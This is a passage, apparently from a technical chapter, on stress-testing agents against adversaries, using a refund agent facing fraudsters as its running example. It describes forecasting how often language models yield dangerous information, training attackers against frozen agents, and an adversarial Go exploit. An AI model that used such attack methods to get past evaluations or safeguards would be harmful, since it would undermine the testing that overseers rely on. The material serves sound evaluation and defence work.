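Here w is how often a situation occurs naturally, divided by how often it occurs in the test. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 leads to a three-order claim, and the agent pays twice on 80 per cent of those claims. A tester runs 300 conversations, half of them with three-order claims, and sees about 120 failures. For each failure, w is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated natural failure rate is 120 × 0.002/300, or 0.08 per cent. In 300 random conversations, the tester would probably have seen no three-order claims. The same test gives the 80 per cent failure rate that an adversary could cause by making a three-order claim every time.

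The method needed 750 driving episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

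All of this relies on earlier versions failing in ways similar to the final one. The tests also vary only the starting situation, which they draw from the ordinary distribution. But a fraudster makes choices throughout the conversation and can create situations that never occur with honest customers.

### Forecasting failures from a small sample

A language model may refuse a request nearly every time but occasionally comply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a particular bad output. A tester can measure this probability by repeated sampling or from the model's output probabilities, even if the model has not yet failed.

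They use the riskiest requests in a small test to predict the riskiest ones in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. They assume that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, fit this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, and extend it to larger n. For example, if one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1 per cent and one in 1,000 has at least 1 per cent, the forecast is 4.6 per cent for one in 10,000 and 12.9 per cent for one in 100,000.

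Jones and colleagues tested the method on four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with automatically generated requests for dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the ten riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

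The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The method also assumes that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that attackers do not adapt. It therefore forecasts the results of many independent attempts. In the airline test described earlier, a forecast based on the simple customer would have missed the strategic customer's higher success rate.

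### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

An adaptive attacker learns from the agent's replies, so a more demanding test is to freeze the agent and train an opponent to beat it. This opponent approximates a best response, and the agent's value against it is an upper limit on the agent's worst-case value. If a simulated fraudster learns to cost the shop an average of 60 per claim, the worst-case value is at most −60, and a better fraudster might lower that limit to −100.

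The tester should measure this average in new conversations, not in those used to pick the opponent. Otherwise maximisation bias will make the opponent look more effective than it is.

Timbers and colleagues tested the approach on Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, two games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Neural-network opponents found between 86 and 97 per cent of the true exploitability. In a larger poker game, the trained opponent found only 69 per cent of the exploitability of a program that always calls, while an older search method designed for poker found 99 per cent. Against a program that plays at random, the trained opponent found 99 per cent and the older method 65. The better method depended on the program being tested, so it is worth running several kinds of search and using the lowest value that any of them finds.

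Failing to find an adversary that beats a program is weak evidence that none exists. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that beat an early version of a program, but they could not find a way to beat versions with at least twice as much training. They think the opponent never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The later versions were probably still beatable, because the program could not beat the stronger levels of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. A shop would have the same problem if a simulated fraudster never received a refund during training. The fraudster might have to practise on a weaker version of the agent first, much as Uesato and colleagues used records from earlier versions.

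In Go, the search for an adversary succeeded and exposed a mistaken value estimate. The opponent steered the game to a position that the program's value network rated as a certain win for the program. The program then passed, which ended the game, and the scoring rules gave the win to the opponent. In one game the program searched far enough to lower its estimate to 0.23, where 1 is a certain win, but passed anyway. Giving the program more time to search made the weakness harder to find but did not remove it. The result depends partly on the scoring rules, because human players would have removed the opponent's dead stones, which could not have escaped capture, and given the program the win.

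The measurement also depends on which agent is trained as the adversary. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a bystander with no direct part in the task to make one side fail, while keeping every other agent's policy fixed. They report that the victims' win rates fell by 87 to 96 per cent on four StarCraft II maps, and by 80 and 40 per cent in two driving tasks. A refund agent that performs well against the most skilled simulated customer could still fail if a courier's employee falsifies a delivery record.

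### Alternating between the agent and the adversary

A developer can also train the agent on the failures that a search finds. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train the agent and its adversary in turn:

1. Give both of them random starting policies.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes and update the agent to increase its reward, then repeat this for a set number of rounds.
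3. Freeze the agent and train the adversary in the same way. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue until the policies settle.

The adversary has to keep learning because an agent that trains against a fixed one may learn to counter only that adversary's habits.

In the experiments, the adversary pushed simulated robots off balance, for instance by applying a force to a hopping robot's foot. The adversary's strength has to suit the task. If it can't apply any force, the method is the same as ordinary training, and if it can apply too much, learning becomes unstable. In the extreme case, the robot can never succeed.

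The trained robots coped better with new adversaries and with changes in mass and friction. They also performed well when nothing was pushing them. The best policy's reward was about 7 per cent higher than with ordinary training for a running robot and about 8 per cent higher for a walking one. It was about 1 per cent lower for the hopping robot and a swimming one, and the same in a balancing task.

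A refund agent would be more likely than the robot to lose benign performance, because checking a claim always delays an honest customer, while a steady gait is useful even when nothing pushes the robot. Training against fraudsters alone could be even worse. Refusing every claim without looking would prevent losses to fraudsters just as well as checking claims, so the agent would have no reason to prefer checking.

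Adding honest customers gives the agent a reason to serve them. It should then learn to check claims only if the share of simulated customers who are fraudsters is above the break-even point. The developer has to choose that share, just as the designer of a contamination set has to choose δ.

### Populations of adversaries

Even an adversary that keeps learning may use only one tactic at a time. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north instead of learning that a strong, steady wind could come from either side, so it may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction.

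One method trains several adversaries alongside the agent and picks one at random for each episode. If the agent overfits to one adversary, another can exploit that. The adversaries start from different random policies to make them diverse.

A test for overfitting paired each agent with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against one adversary earned high rewards against that adversary but did very badly against the others. Agents trained against three did well against nearly all of them.

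Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the agents with no adversary present, on robots whose body parts had unfamiliar levels of friction. The table gives the average rewards. The last column is for the agent trained with random changes in friction and mass instead of an adversary.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random friction and mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
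| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of three adversaries worked better than training against one on all three robots, though only slightly on the ant. On the hopper, the reward stopped improving after about three adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total experience constant, so each adversary in a larger population had less practice, but they did not establish that this was the cause. They also have no firm theoretical explanation for why populations help.

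Random variation did best on two robots and worst on the third, the half-cheetah. That agent had learned to do well only at low friction, and it scored poorly even on the range of conditions it had trained on. Training with a different range of friction fixed this. Random variation is therefore an easier alternative to an adversary when the designer knows what may vary and chooses the range well.

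The average loss against a population of adversaries can also hide a weakness. Suppose a refund agent trains against five simulated fraudsters, loses nothing to four of them and loses 100 to the fifth. Its average loss is 20, but a real fraudster would use the fifth tactic. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest training only against the strongest adversaries in the population, which would give the fifth fraudster more weight.

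### Why an adversary may sabotage a shared task

In a zero-sum game, an adversary raises its own reward by lowering the agent's, but in a cooperative task it can lower the agent's reward by refusing to cooperate, which teaches the agent nothing.

Suppose an agent and an honest customer must each choose how to return a parcel, by post or at a shop, without knowing the other's choice. Both earn 1 if they choose the same method and 0 if they don't. The customer can also end the conversation, which gives both of them −1. A simulated customer who learns only to lower the agent's reward will end every conversation. The agent then earns −1 whatever it does, so it cannot improve.

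Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, use a game like this to explain the problem. Their solution is to require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its behaviour must be the best choice for its own reward with at least one possible partner:

min over b of U(π, b), where b is a best response to some policy π′

Here U(π, b) is the agent's expected reward when it follows policy π and the adversary behaves as b. The rule excludes ending the conversation, because that is never the customer's best choice. It allows insisting on the shop, because that would be the best choice with an agent that offers the shop. An agent that always offers post earns 0 against a customer who insists on the shop, but the agent can learn to offer each method half the time, which guarantees an average reward of 0.5 against any rational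 customer.

To enforce the rule, the algorithm gives each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximise its own reward when paired with the manipulator. The manipulator chooses its behaviour so that what the adversary learns will harm the agent under test. In the parcel example, the manipulator would keep choosing the shop until the simulated customer did too. To steer the adversary, the manipulator has to calculate how its behaviour will change the adversary's next learning step. The developer discards the manipulator after training.

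Lauffer and colleagues tested the algorithm in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together. To discover different strategies, they first used it to train pairs of cooks to work well together but badly with cooks from other pairs. Without the rationality rule, cooks scored 240 with their own partners but only 1.25 with others, because they stood in front of the plates to stop strangers from finishing a dish. Cooks trained with an earlier method designed to prevent sabotage scored 220 and 2. With the rule, cooks scored 240 with either kind of partner, which suggests that this kitchen layout allows few truly incompatible strategies.

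They then searched for rational partners that would expose weaknesses in a fixed cook. One cook, trained with copies of itself, normally earned 240 but only 4.6 with a partner the search found. The cook expected both of them to move clockwise around the kitchen, and the new partner moved anticlockwise. A high value learned with familiar partners can therefore fall sharply with a new partner, even one who is trying to do the job.

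In another game, players earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour. Lauffer and colleagues tested agents with two kinds of rational attack. The direct attack minimises the agent's reward. The regret attack searches for a partner with whom a second agent does well and the tested agent does badly.

| How the agent trained | Reward under direct attack | Reward under regret attack |
|---|---|---|
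| With copies of itself | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational direct adversary | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational regret adversary | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Against an unrestricted direct adversary | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An operator who used only the direct attack would have judged the first agent the most robust, but the regret attack showed that it was far weaker than the next two. The last agent learned nothing useful because its adversary sabotaged every game.

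For a refund agent, a developer could reward a simulated fraudster with the money it obtains, minus the cost of any forgery. The fraudster would have no reason to waste the agent's time without making a claim. But this reward would leave out real attackers who want to cause harm even if they gain nothing, as some of Tay's users may have. In the coin game, every agent earned 0 against an unrestricted adversary, which could refuse to collect coins. No training can make an agent succeed with such a partner, although a shop can still train its agent to limit the damage.

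### Testing an agent after adversarial training

Suppose a developer trains a refund agent against an automated attacker, and the attacker's success rate falls from 40 to 2 per cent. The 2 per cent applies only to the attacker the agent learned to resist. If a new attacker, trained against the finished agent, succeeds 25 per cent of the time, the operator should plan for a success rate of at least 25 per cent.

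The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues trained against one adversary had this problem. Their rewards were high at the end of training but collapsed when the adversary changed. Pinto and colleagues avoided it in one of their tests by freezing each finished agent and training a new adversary against it. A fairer comparison would give adversaries equal training against the old and new agents. If the old agent's adversary trained longer, part of the new agent's apparent improvement could come from facing a weaker adversary.

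A developer's new attacker may share its starting model, prompts and list of tactics with the one used in training. An outside tester with different methods would provide stronger evidence, because results can depend on the attack. In the coin game, the two attacks ranked the same agents in opposite orders. The tester should also measure success with honest customers.

### Cycling and cost

Alternating training can cycle. Suppose the refund agent asks for a photo, and the simulated fraudster learns to forge photos. The agent switches to asking for a courier's statement, the fraudster learns to forge that instead, and the agent goes back to photos. Each responds well to the other's latest policy, but the agent never learns to mix the two requests.

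*ApproxED* (2023) reports that earlier methods of finding an equilibrium usually cycled or diverged. Its own methods train policies to minimise their estimated exploitability, using learned best responses, and outperformed earlier ones on a range of games with continuous choices. Lauffer and colleagues saw cycling in rock-paper-scissors with both ordinary adversarial training and their own algorithm. Their algorithm settled on random play when the manipulator looked more than eight learning steps ahead, but they cannot guarantee that it will always find a rational strategy.

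Looking ahead takes more computation. In the experiments, training cooks to be incompatible took about twice as long as ordinary training, because it doubled the number of agents. Adding manipulators slowed training by another factor of about three. The algorithm also needs large batches of experience, because its estimates of how one agent affects another's learning are noisy.

Testing can take a lot of computation even if the agent isn't trained any further. To train one opponent for a game such as Go or chess, Timbers and colleagues ran 68 specialised processors for a day, 64 to play games and four to learn from them. The shop would have to repeat its search whenever the agent changed, because an opponent trained against the old policy might miss a new weakness. A fraudster could also keep using any old weakness that the change didn't fix.

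## Estimating who is on the other side

An agent that withstands fraudsters by checking every claim earns 2 less from each honest customer. It could avoid most of that loss if it could tell the two groups apart. It can try to do this by keeping a separate value estimate for each type of customer, along with a belief, which is its estimate of how likely the current customer is to be of each type.

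### A value for each type of user

Write b for the agent's belief that the customer is a fraudster. The value of option a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = (1 − b) × Q(s, a, honest) + b × Q(s, a, fraudster)

This is the same average over honest customers and fraudsters as before, but with b, which describes one customer, in place of ε, which described all of them. The agent should therefore check whenever b exceeds the break-even share of about 1.96 per cent.

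The belief starts at the share of fraudsters among all customers and changes with the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the change, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds of fraud = old odds × (share of fraudsters who show the sign / share of honest customers who show it)

Suppose 1 per cent of customers are fraudsters. Customers demand payment within the hour in 30 per cent of false claims and 10 per cent of true ones. When a customer makes this demand, the odds of fraud rise from 1:99 to 3:99, so the agent's belief that the customer is a fraudster rises to 2.94 per cent. Trusting is then worth 6.76 and checking 7.76, so the agent checks, even though about 97 out of 100 such customers are honest. When a customer doesn't make the demand, the belief falls to 0.78 per cent and the agent pays without checking.

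This agent earns 9.00 per claim on average, compared with 8.90 for trusting everyone and 7.92 for checking everyone. The gain is small because 70 per cent of fraudsters don't show the sign.

The agent also needs information that honest customers can't supply. Someone has to study real fraud to learn how often fraudsters show a sign.

### When fraudsters avoid the sign

Fraudsters who learn about the rule will stop demanding quick payment. Their claims then look like ordinary ones, so the agent's belief stays near 1 per cent and it pays them all. Its average earnings fall to 8.70 per claim, less than if it ignored demands for quick payment, because it still delays honest customers who are in a hurry. If easy refunds then attract more fraudsters and their share rises to 10 per cent, the agent loses 1.18 per claim until someone updates the 1 per cent starting belief.

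*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) studies how far an agent should act on a possibly wrong belief about the other party. It compares the agent's payoff with what the agent could have earned by knowing the other party's true strategy. The paper calls the largest shortfall the missed opportunity when the belief is correct, and the risk when the belief may be wrong.

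Li and colleagues use the example of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the agent acts on its belief with probability λ and otherwise tosses a fair coin. It then has a missed opportunity of 1 − λ and a risk of 1 + λ. They prove that no strategy can improve one of these numbers without worsening the other, so reducing the missed opportunity increases the risk by the same amount.

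The refund agent faces a much worse tradeoff. If it believes a customer is honest and trusts them with probability λ, it forgoes 2(1 − λ) when the belief is right and loses 100λ when it is wrong. Raising λ therefore adds 50 units of possible loss for each unit of possible gain.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues computed the poker strategies described earlier using restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows a known strategy in only a fraction of hands. The method suits a player who faces a new version of a familiar program and expects it to play, say, 75 per cent of hands as the old version did.

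Let m be the learned model of the opponent's strategy, and p the probability that the opponent follows it. Before each hand, a hidden draw decides whether the opponent has to play m or can play anything. The agent knows p but doesn't see the draw. Its restricted Nash response is its strategy in an equilibrium of this modified game, which maximises

p × u(π, m) + (1 − p) × min over b of u(π, b)

Here u is the agent's expected payoff, as in the definition of exploitability. At p = 0, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy of the original game. At p = 1, it plays a best response to the model and has no protection if the model is wrong.

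No strategy that is at least as safe as π does better against the model m. Let v be the value of the game and ε the exploitability of π, so π earns v − ε against the free opponent. Any other strategy with an exploitability of at most ε earns at least v − ε against that opponent. If it also earned more than π against m, its weighted total would be higher than π's, which is impossible because π has the highest total.

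Varying p traces a curve of winnings against the model versus exploitability. Because the curve bends sharply, giving up a small amount of winnings can greatly reduce exploitability. The table shows Johanson and colleagues' results for six opponents, with p chosen to keep exploitability near 100. Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and the averages cover the same eight opponents as before.

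| Program modelled | Best response: winnings from it | Restricted response: winnings from it | Near-equilibrium program: winnings from it | Best response: average | Restricted response: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −14 | 57 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −11 | 58 |
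| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 54 |

The restricted responses kept nearly all the winnings from the three S programs, but only 28 per cent of those from A80. The near-equilibrium program averaged 56, so a restricted response was useful mainly when the agent had a good idea of which opponent it faced.

Johanson and colleagues also let a program choose among four prepared responses according to how much each was winning. The program won more than the near-equilibrium program did against two opponents it had no model of when the prepared responses were restricted, but it did poorly with ordinary best responses.

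*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports more recent results from Leduc poker, a small poker game. At p = 0.5, a restricted response to an opponent who called too often captured 46 per cent of the best response's gain and was only 6 per cent as exploitable. Against an opponent who played close to equilibrium, almost no gain was available at low exploitability.

The refund agent has only two options, and randomising between them just moves it along a straight line, so it has no such bend to use. Its restricted response is to trust when p is above 98.04 per cent and check when p is below that.

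### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A fixed p ignores what has happened so far in the match. The method of Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, lets an agent take larger risks after its opponent has made mistakes. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe how it works. The agent keeps an account, k, of what those mistakes have been worth. The account starts at zero, and each round has three steps:

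1. The agent calculates a best response to its current model of the opponent, and the exploitability of that response.
2. If the exploitability is no more than k, the agent plays the best response. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium strategy.
3. The agent adds to k its expected payoff given the opponent's observed move, minus the value of the game. For anything it did not observe, it assumes the most harmful behaviour consistent with what it saw.

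The account uses expected payoffs, so a lucky card does not count as a mistake by the opponent. The account can't fall below zero, because the agent never plays a strategy that could lose more than k. The agent's expected surplus over the value of the game is at least the expected account, so over T rounds its expected total is at least T times the value of the game, whatever the opponent does.

Some games never allow this kind of exploitation. In rock-paper-scissors, random play averages 0 against every opponent, so k stays at zero and the agent can never deviate from random play. If the opponent also had a fourth move that lost to everything, each use of it against random play would add 1 to k. The agent could then risk playing rock with certainty for one round, a strategy with an exploitability of 1.

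To apply the method to refunds, treat all customers as one opponent. Checking guarantees at least 0, and each true claim checked earns 8. After 13 true claims, k is 104, which is enough to cover the loss if the next claim is false, so the agent can trust the next customer. If that claim is true, k rises to 114, and if it is false, k falls to 4.

The shop may not learn for weeks whether a claim it paid was true. Until it does, the third step requires the agent to assume the claim was false and deduct 100. A shop that finds out slowly could therefore have only a few unconfirmed payments at a time.

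The guarantee is also weak for a shop, because the shop would earn 0 even if every customer were a fraudster. A shop that could have earned 10,400 by checking 1,300 honest customers might earn nothing, and the guarantee would still hold.

The original algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for very large games. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy. Their agent's expected payoff never falls below that worst case, which may itself be poor. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the fact that limited computation may already leave ordinary strategies exploitable.

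Another difficulty arises when an agent sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Lattimore proved in 2015 that such an agent can't always keep its total loss relative to one fixed option below a constant while also learning to match the best of the others. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) shows how to avoid this limit under an assumption about the safe strategy. A refund agent that checks claims avoids part of the problem, because a check that establishes the truth also shows what trusting would have earned. But checks don't show how many more fraudsters would have come if the agent had trusted everyone.

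### Fraudsters who behave well first

An adversary can also earn the agent's trust before exploiting it. Suppose an agent assumes that each claim a fraudster makes has a 50 per cent chance of being true. After a customer makes five true claims, Bayes' rule lowers the agent's estimate of the probability that the customer is a fraudster from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent. But a patient fraudster would always make those five true claims, so they aren't evidence against that kind of fraud, and the estimate should have stayed at 1 per cent. The agents in TACT-Bench may have made a similar mistake when they failed more often after completing an honest task.

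Li and Huang tested their poker agent against an opponent of this kind. The agent models only the opponent's statistically clear deviations from equilibrium play, and computes restricted responses to that model for several values of p. Before using a response, it calculates the response's exact exploitability and rejects any response that exceeds a fixed limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but can't raise its expected loss above the limit.

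The deceptive opponent first played badly to invite exploitation, then switched to a best response. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 without a budget.

Against 24 fixed opponents, the agent gained 0.209 chips per hand by the end of the match, while an agent with perfect knowledge of each opponent would have gained 1.169. Another agent used the same model but switched at random between full best responses and equilibrium play. It gained slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04, nearly 14 times the budget.

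Waiting for evidence accounted for much of the lost gain. It took about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent's rate of taking some action had risen from 10 to 28 per cent, but a match of 800 hands supplied only tens of observations for each kind of situation. A shop would see far fewer claims from any one customer.

A shop could instead keep a separate account k for each customer. A customer who had made 13 claims, all checked and found true, could then receive one refund of up to 100 without a check. If the claim for that refund was false, the shop would still be at least 4 ahead on that customer. Few people ever make 13 claims, so the shop would probably have to count profits on their purchases too.

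### Limits outside two-player zero-sum games

These guarantees depend on the opponent gaining exactly what the agent loses. When the players' interests partly overlap, an opponent who wants to gain may behave differently from one who wants to cause harm. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) illustrates this with a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which some pairs of moves help or hurt both players. The best reply to a predicted move earns 1.5 if the prediction is right, −0.5 against an opponent who maximises their own payoff, and −1.5 against one who only wants to harm the agent.

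A limit on the worst-case loss can also stop working. Damer and Gini describe a punishing move, which gives the agent the same bad outcome whatever it does. For example, a customer might be able to win a payment dispute with their bank and cost the shop 100, whether the agent trusted or checked them. Every option then has a worst case of −100, so the limit rules out none of them, and the agent plays a best response to its prediction.

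Restricted Nash response is less predictable in these games, because raising p can suddenly move the agent to a different equilibrium and even lower its payoff against the prediction. Damer and Gini's alternative assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with probability w and otherwise maximises its own payoff. It also sets a separate limit on the worst-case loss. An operator could use w to prepare for fraudsters who want money and the loss limit to prepare for vandals.

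With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a fixed value. Jeary and Turrini note that even for very small games of this kind, researchers have not settled which strategy to call optimal. They suggest using the starting strategy's worst-case payoff as the guarantee in these games too.

An agent that meets the same party repeatedly can also try to make exploitation unprofitable. *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) describes an algorithm that adapts to several classes of opponent but switches to enforcing a fair outcome when it detects evidence of exploitation. A shop could respond to fraud by checking all of a customer's later claims, though this won't deter someone who can open a new account.

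### Blurring the evidence

An adversary can also make honest people look more like fraudsters. Suppose fraudsters publish a popular complaint template that demands payment within the hour, and honest customers start to copy it. If the demand is then only 1.5 times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers, seeing it raises the agent's estimated probability of fraud from 1 to 1.49 per cent, and the agent pays.

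*Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (Fujimoto and Pedersen, 2021) calls this kind of interference obfuscation. Its example is a mediator who quietly prolongs a dispute because they sell something that gains value while negotiations stall. In a preliminary experiment, two agents learned to trade by exchanging messages and inferring which item the other held. Agents trained normally nearly always found the best policy within about 1,000 episodes, but agents whose beliefs had been altered during training found it much less often.

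The attacker in that experiment had access to the agents' internal parameters and changed their beliefs directly, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could do the same damage by sending misleading messages. It still suggests that agents that rely on beliefs about each other need to protect those beliefs as well as their observations.

### Changing the payoffs instead

A shop can also use better verification, loss caps and reversible payments to change the payoffs, so that it loses less when its belief is wrong.

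Suppose the shop can look up the courier's delivery record automatically, so that checking an honest customer loses 0.5 instead of 2. Checking is then worthwhile once the belief in fraud exceeds about 0.5 per cent, so the agent can check nearly everyone. If fraudsters can get past the original, slower check 30 per cent of the time, checking a fraudster is worth −30 and the break-even belief rises to 2.78 per cent. That 30 per cent is likely to grow, because the fraudsters who keep coming will tend to be those who can forge evidence.

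A loss cap gives the agent an option between trusting and checking. Suppose the agent pays 20 immediately and the rest after checking, and that doing so is worth 9 if the customer is honest.

| Option | Honest customer | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in full at once | +10 | −100 |
| Pay 20 at once, the rest after a check | +9 | −20 |
| Check first | +8 | 0 |

Paying in full is best when the estimated probability of fraud is below 1/81 (1.23 per cent). Checking first is best when it is above 1/21 (4.76 per cent), and the capped payment is best in between. For the customer who demands payment within the hour, the estimated probability of fraud is 2.94 per cent, and the capped payment is worth 8.15, compared with 7.76 for checking first.

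The cap also puts a bend in the trade-off between fraud losses and honest earnings, which was a straight line for the two-option agent. An agent that trusts one customer in five and checks the rest risks an average of 20 per fraudster and earns 8.4 per honest customer. An agent that caps the payment risks the same 20 but earns 9.

Capping the payment also limits the damage from a mistaken belief. Suppose the agent believes 1 per cent of customers are fraudsters when the true share is 10 per cent. Paying in full then loses an average of 1 per claim, while the capped payment still earns 6.1.

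A cap on each claim doesn't stop someone from filing 50 false claims and taking 1,000. The shop could also limit the total it pays before checking claims to 500 a day, enough for 25 capped payments. Fraudsters could then take no more than 500 a day this way, however many accounts they opened. They could still use up the allowance every morning, and honest customers would then have to wait for their claims to be checked.

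Reversible payments reduce the loss from the agent's mistakes. If the shop can recover 90 per cent of a false refund, trusting a fraudster costs 10 instead of 100, and the break-even belief rises from 1.96 to 16.7 per cent. This works only if the shop discovers the fraud before the fraudster moves the money. Store credit, for example, is easy to cancel until the customer spends it on a gift card, so the shop would have to block gift card purchases until the courier replies.
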